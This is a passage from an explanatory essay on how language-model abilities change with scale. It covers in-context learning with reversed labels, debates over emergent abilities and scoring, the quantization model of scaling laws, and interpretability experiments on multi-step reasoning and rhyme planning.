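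A small model trained only on stories has never gone through this second stage, so it might lack whatever the stage adds. Pachocki's account is more favourable to premise 5, because he describes the later stages as drawing out abilities that a model already has. GPT-4 could already make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), which prompted OpenAI to train later models to do it well. If he is right, the principle was in place before reinforcement learning began. But the losses can't confirm this, because chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss.

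### Examples with the wrong labels

Large and small models can respond to the same prompt in opposite ways. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt included several examples with the answers reversed, so that a glowing review was labelled "negative". The researchers then asked the model about a new review and scored its answer against the review's true sentiment.

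When given example reviews with reversed labels, small models mostly ignored the labels and went on calling good reviews positive. Large models tended to follow the examples. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's larger models fell from 90% to 22.5%, far below the 50% it would have got by guessing, so it had learned the reversed rule. Large models were also better at working out what the labels meant in another experiment, where the researchers replaced them with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar".

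Anyone who had studied only the small models would have predicted the wrong answer. But this reversal doesn't require a new mechanism. Suppose every model adds up two influences, one from what it knows about the word "positive" and one from the examples in the prompt. For a good review, let its knowledge add 2 to the score of "positive". If reversed examples subtract 1 in a small model and 3 in a large one, the totals are 1 and −1. The standard formula for turning a score into a probability,

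p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)),

gives "positive" a probability of 73% in the small model and 27% in the large one. The two models have the same parts, and only the strength of one influence has changed.

Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that some attention heads matter more as models grow. The finding fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the heads that learn a task from examples may not be the ones that override what a model learned in training. Researchers could test the explanation by strengthening the output of the relevant heads in a small model. If the model then followed the reversed labels, that would show it already had the mechanism.

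### Sudden jumps and how to score them

Some abilities seem to be missing from small models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On several tasks, including some arithmetic, models scored about as well as random guessing until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

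Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a marker gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score is *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting a token right | Loss per token | Perfect answers |
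|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The first column increases steadily, but the last stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps became gradual improvements. They also created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

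Their argument explains a jump after the fact, but some scores are still hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examined multiple-choice tests, whose scores are especially hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3. If the three wrong answers get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, the model picks the right one, but if they get 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, it picks a wrong one. So a forecaster also has to predict how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers, which the average loss doesn't show.

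More recent work has found sudden changes beneath smooth averages, although it follows models through training instead of comparing sizes. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* tracked a million tokens of unseen text through five training runs. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, at surprisingly similar points in different runs. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) argue that breakthroughs happen throughout training and that averaging everything into one number hides them. They developed a way to find these breakthroughs by splitting up changes in the loss. A smooth curve can therefore hide a jump, even though Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a harsh score can create one.

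Neither kind of curve can show whether premise 5 is true, because the premise is about mechanisms. In Nanda's small network, accuracy on new sums jumped only after the network had spent thousands of steps building a new mechanism, the clock method. In the table above, the share of perfect answers also jumps, but the model only gets a little more reliable at what it already does.

OpenAI's recent results in mathematics could be an example of either. Its researchers had been giving models open problems for over a year, and Pachocki says groundbreaking results began when they switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. A proof with a thousand steps fails if any step is wrong and goes uncorrected. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete such a proof about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% it would succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it would succeed 90% of the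 time. A modest gain in reliability could therefore have been enough, but the model may also have acquired a better way of searching for proofs. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.7.

### Many separate skills under one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a way to reconcile smooth losses with sudden new abilities. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises their three assumptions. A network learns separate computations, or "quanta", that each reduce the loss. It learns the most useful ones first. And how often the quanta are useful falls off according to a power law. If we call them skills and number them in the order in which the network learns them, then

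use of skill k ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

To find how much a network still lacks after learning the first *n* skills, add up the use of all the later ones. The sum is close to the area under the curve from *n* onwards, which is n^(−α)/α. As a share of all use, this is roughly

share left ≈ n^(−α).

If each missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever a text requires it, the total loss is a constant plus a multiple of n^(−α). The number of skills a network can learn, *n*, presumably grows as a power of its training computation. Substituting that power for *n* gives a curve of the same form as OpenAI's L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

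With *α* = 0.1, a thousand skills leave about half of all use uncovered, and a million leave about a quarter. Halving the uncovered share again takes about a thousand times as many skills, so a network would need 10²⁰ skills to reduce it to 1%. The curve is smooth because each skill contributes so little. Even if a network learned the thousandth skill all at once, it would improve only about one prediction in 21,000.

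Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted curve on artificial tasks made up of many small puzzles, some much more common than others. They also automatically grouped language models' predictions by how each would change the weights in training, assuming that predictions with similar effects use the same skill. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed the expected power law, but the researchers call this finding tentative.

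*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts how loss falls as networks grow but usually underestimates how fast it falls as training continues. If a network needs a certain number of examples of each skill, it takes about k^(α+1) steps to learn skill *k*. The share left after *S* steps is then about S^(−α/(α+1)), which falls more slowly than S^(−α). The paper proposes a "Domino" model in which networks learn skills one after another. In this model, with the kind of optimiser most companies use, each skill takes about the same time to learn, so the slower fall disappears. The paper doesn't claim that this model fully describes real training either.

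Scaling laws predict loss without explaining how size reduces it, as Mircea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They suggest that training slows down because improving some predictions makes others worse, and that this conflict does less harm in larger models. If so, part of what size adds is less interference between skills that small models also have.

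### What could be in the tail

Premise 5 is compatible with the quantization model if the skills a network learns late use the same methods as the skills it learns early. A small model might learn early how to look up what a name refers to, copy a phrase and match a verb to its subject. A large model would then apply these methods to millions of rarer names, phrases and constructions. On this reading, the tail of rare skills adds content but no new principles, so a toy model could have every principle while covering only half of what people write about.

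*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* gives this reading some support. It describes models as learning short, common word sequences first, then gradually refining their predictions for rare ones. But it argues that some abilities depend on others, so models can't learn skills purely in order of frequency.

The tail could equally contain mechanisms of a new kind. Very few sentences on the internet require a reader to notice that an argument has gone wrong and find the faulty step, so a network might learn this skill late even if its mechanism is unlike any the network learned before. But mathematicians use the skill often, so how frequently a skill comes up in ordinary text is a poor guide to how much it matters for a particular task. The formula can't distinguish between the two readings because it accounts only for how often each skill is useful, not how it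 works.

The answer also depends on which small model we start from. A standard one-layer transformer can't form an induction head, but a two-layer one can, so adding a second layer makes at least one new mechanism possible. Nobody knows whether the list of mechanisms is complete at four layers or keeps growing as models approach the size of GPT-4.

### How to tell content from principle

Multi-step reasoning is a good test case because researchers can separate the facts it requires from the method of combining them. The question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" requires the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The method is to use the answer to one question as the subject of the next.

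A small model that gets this wrong may be missing the fact that Dallas is in Texas. So a researcher should first test each fact separately and keep only the questions for which the model gets both facts right. If small models still fail these questions while large ones succeed, missing facts can't be the explanation. But if a small model began to answer questions like the one about Dallas after researchers trained it on more facts about cities and states, without enlarging it, then it had probably lacked only those facts.

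Correctly naming the capital of the state containing Dallas doesn't show that a model reasons in two steps, because it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same study where they traced its addition. They found features for Texas that were active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a memorised association at the same time.

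The same experiment on small models would show whether they take the intermediate step. If they did, large models might differ only in knowing more facts or chaining more steps. That would favour premise 5, since an induction head already does a simple form of chaining when it uses the output of an earlier head. If small models knew both facts but never combined them, however much training they received, the two-step method would be a good candidate for a new principle.

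Planning ahead is harder to explain as chaining facts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had therefore chosen a possible ending in advance and written towards it.

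A small model could produce a rhyme without planning it, by writing most of the line and then choosing a rhyming word that fits. To find out whether it plans, researchers would have to look for the rhyming word in the model's activity at the end of the first line and check whether changing it there also changes the middle of the second line. They should use words the small model knows well and rhymes it can complete, or else its failure to plan might again be only a lack of vocabulary. A stronger test would be to write a program from the explanation of the small model, give it the large model's vocabulary and rhymes, and compare its lines with the large model's. If the program's lines went wrong mainly where an early word had to prepare for a later one, adding more vocabulary would be unlikely to fix them.
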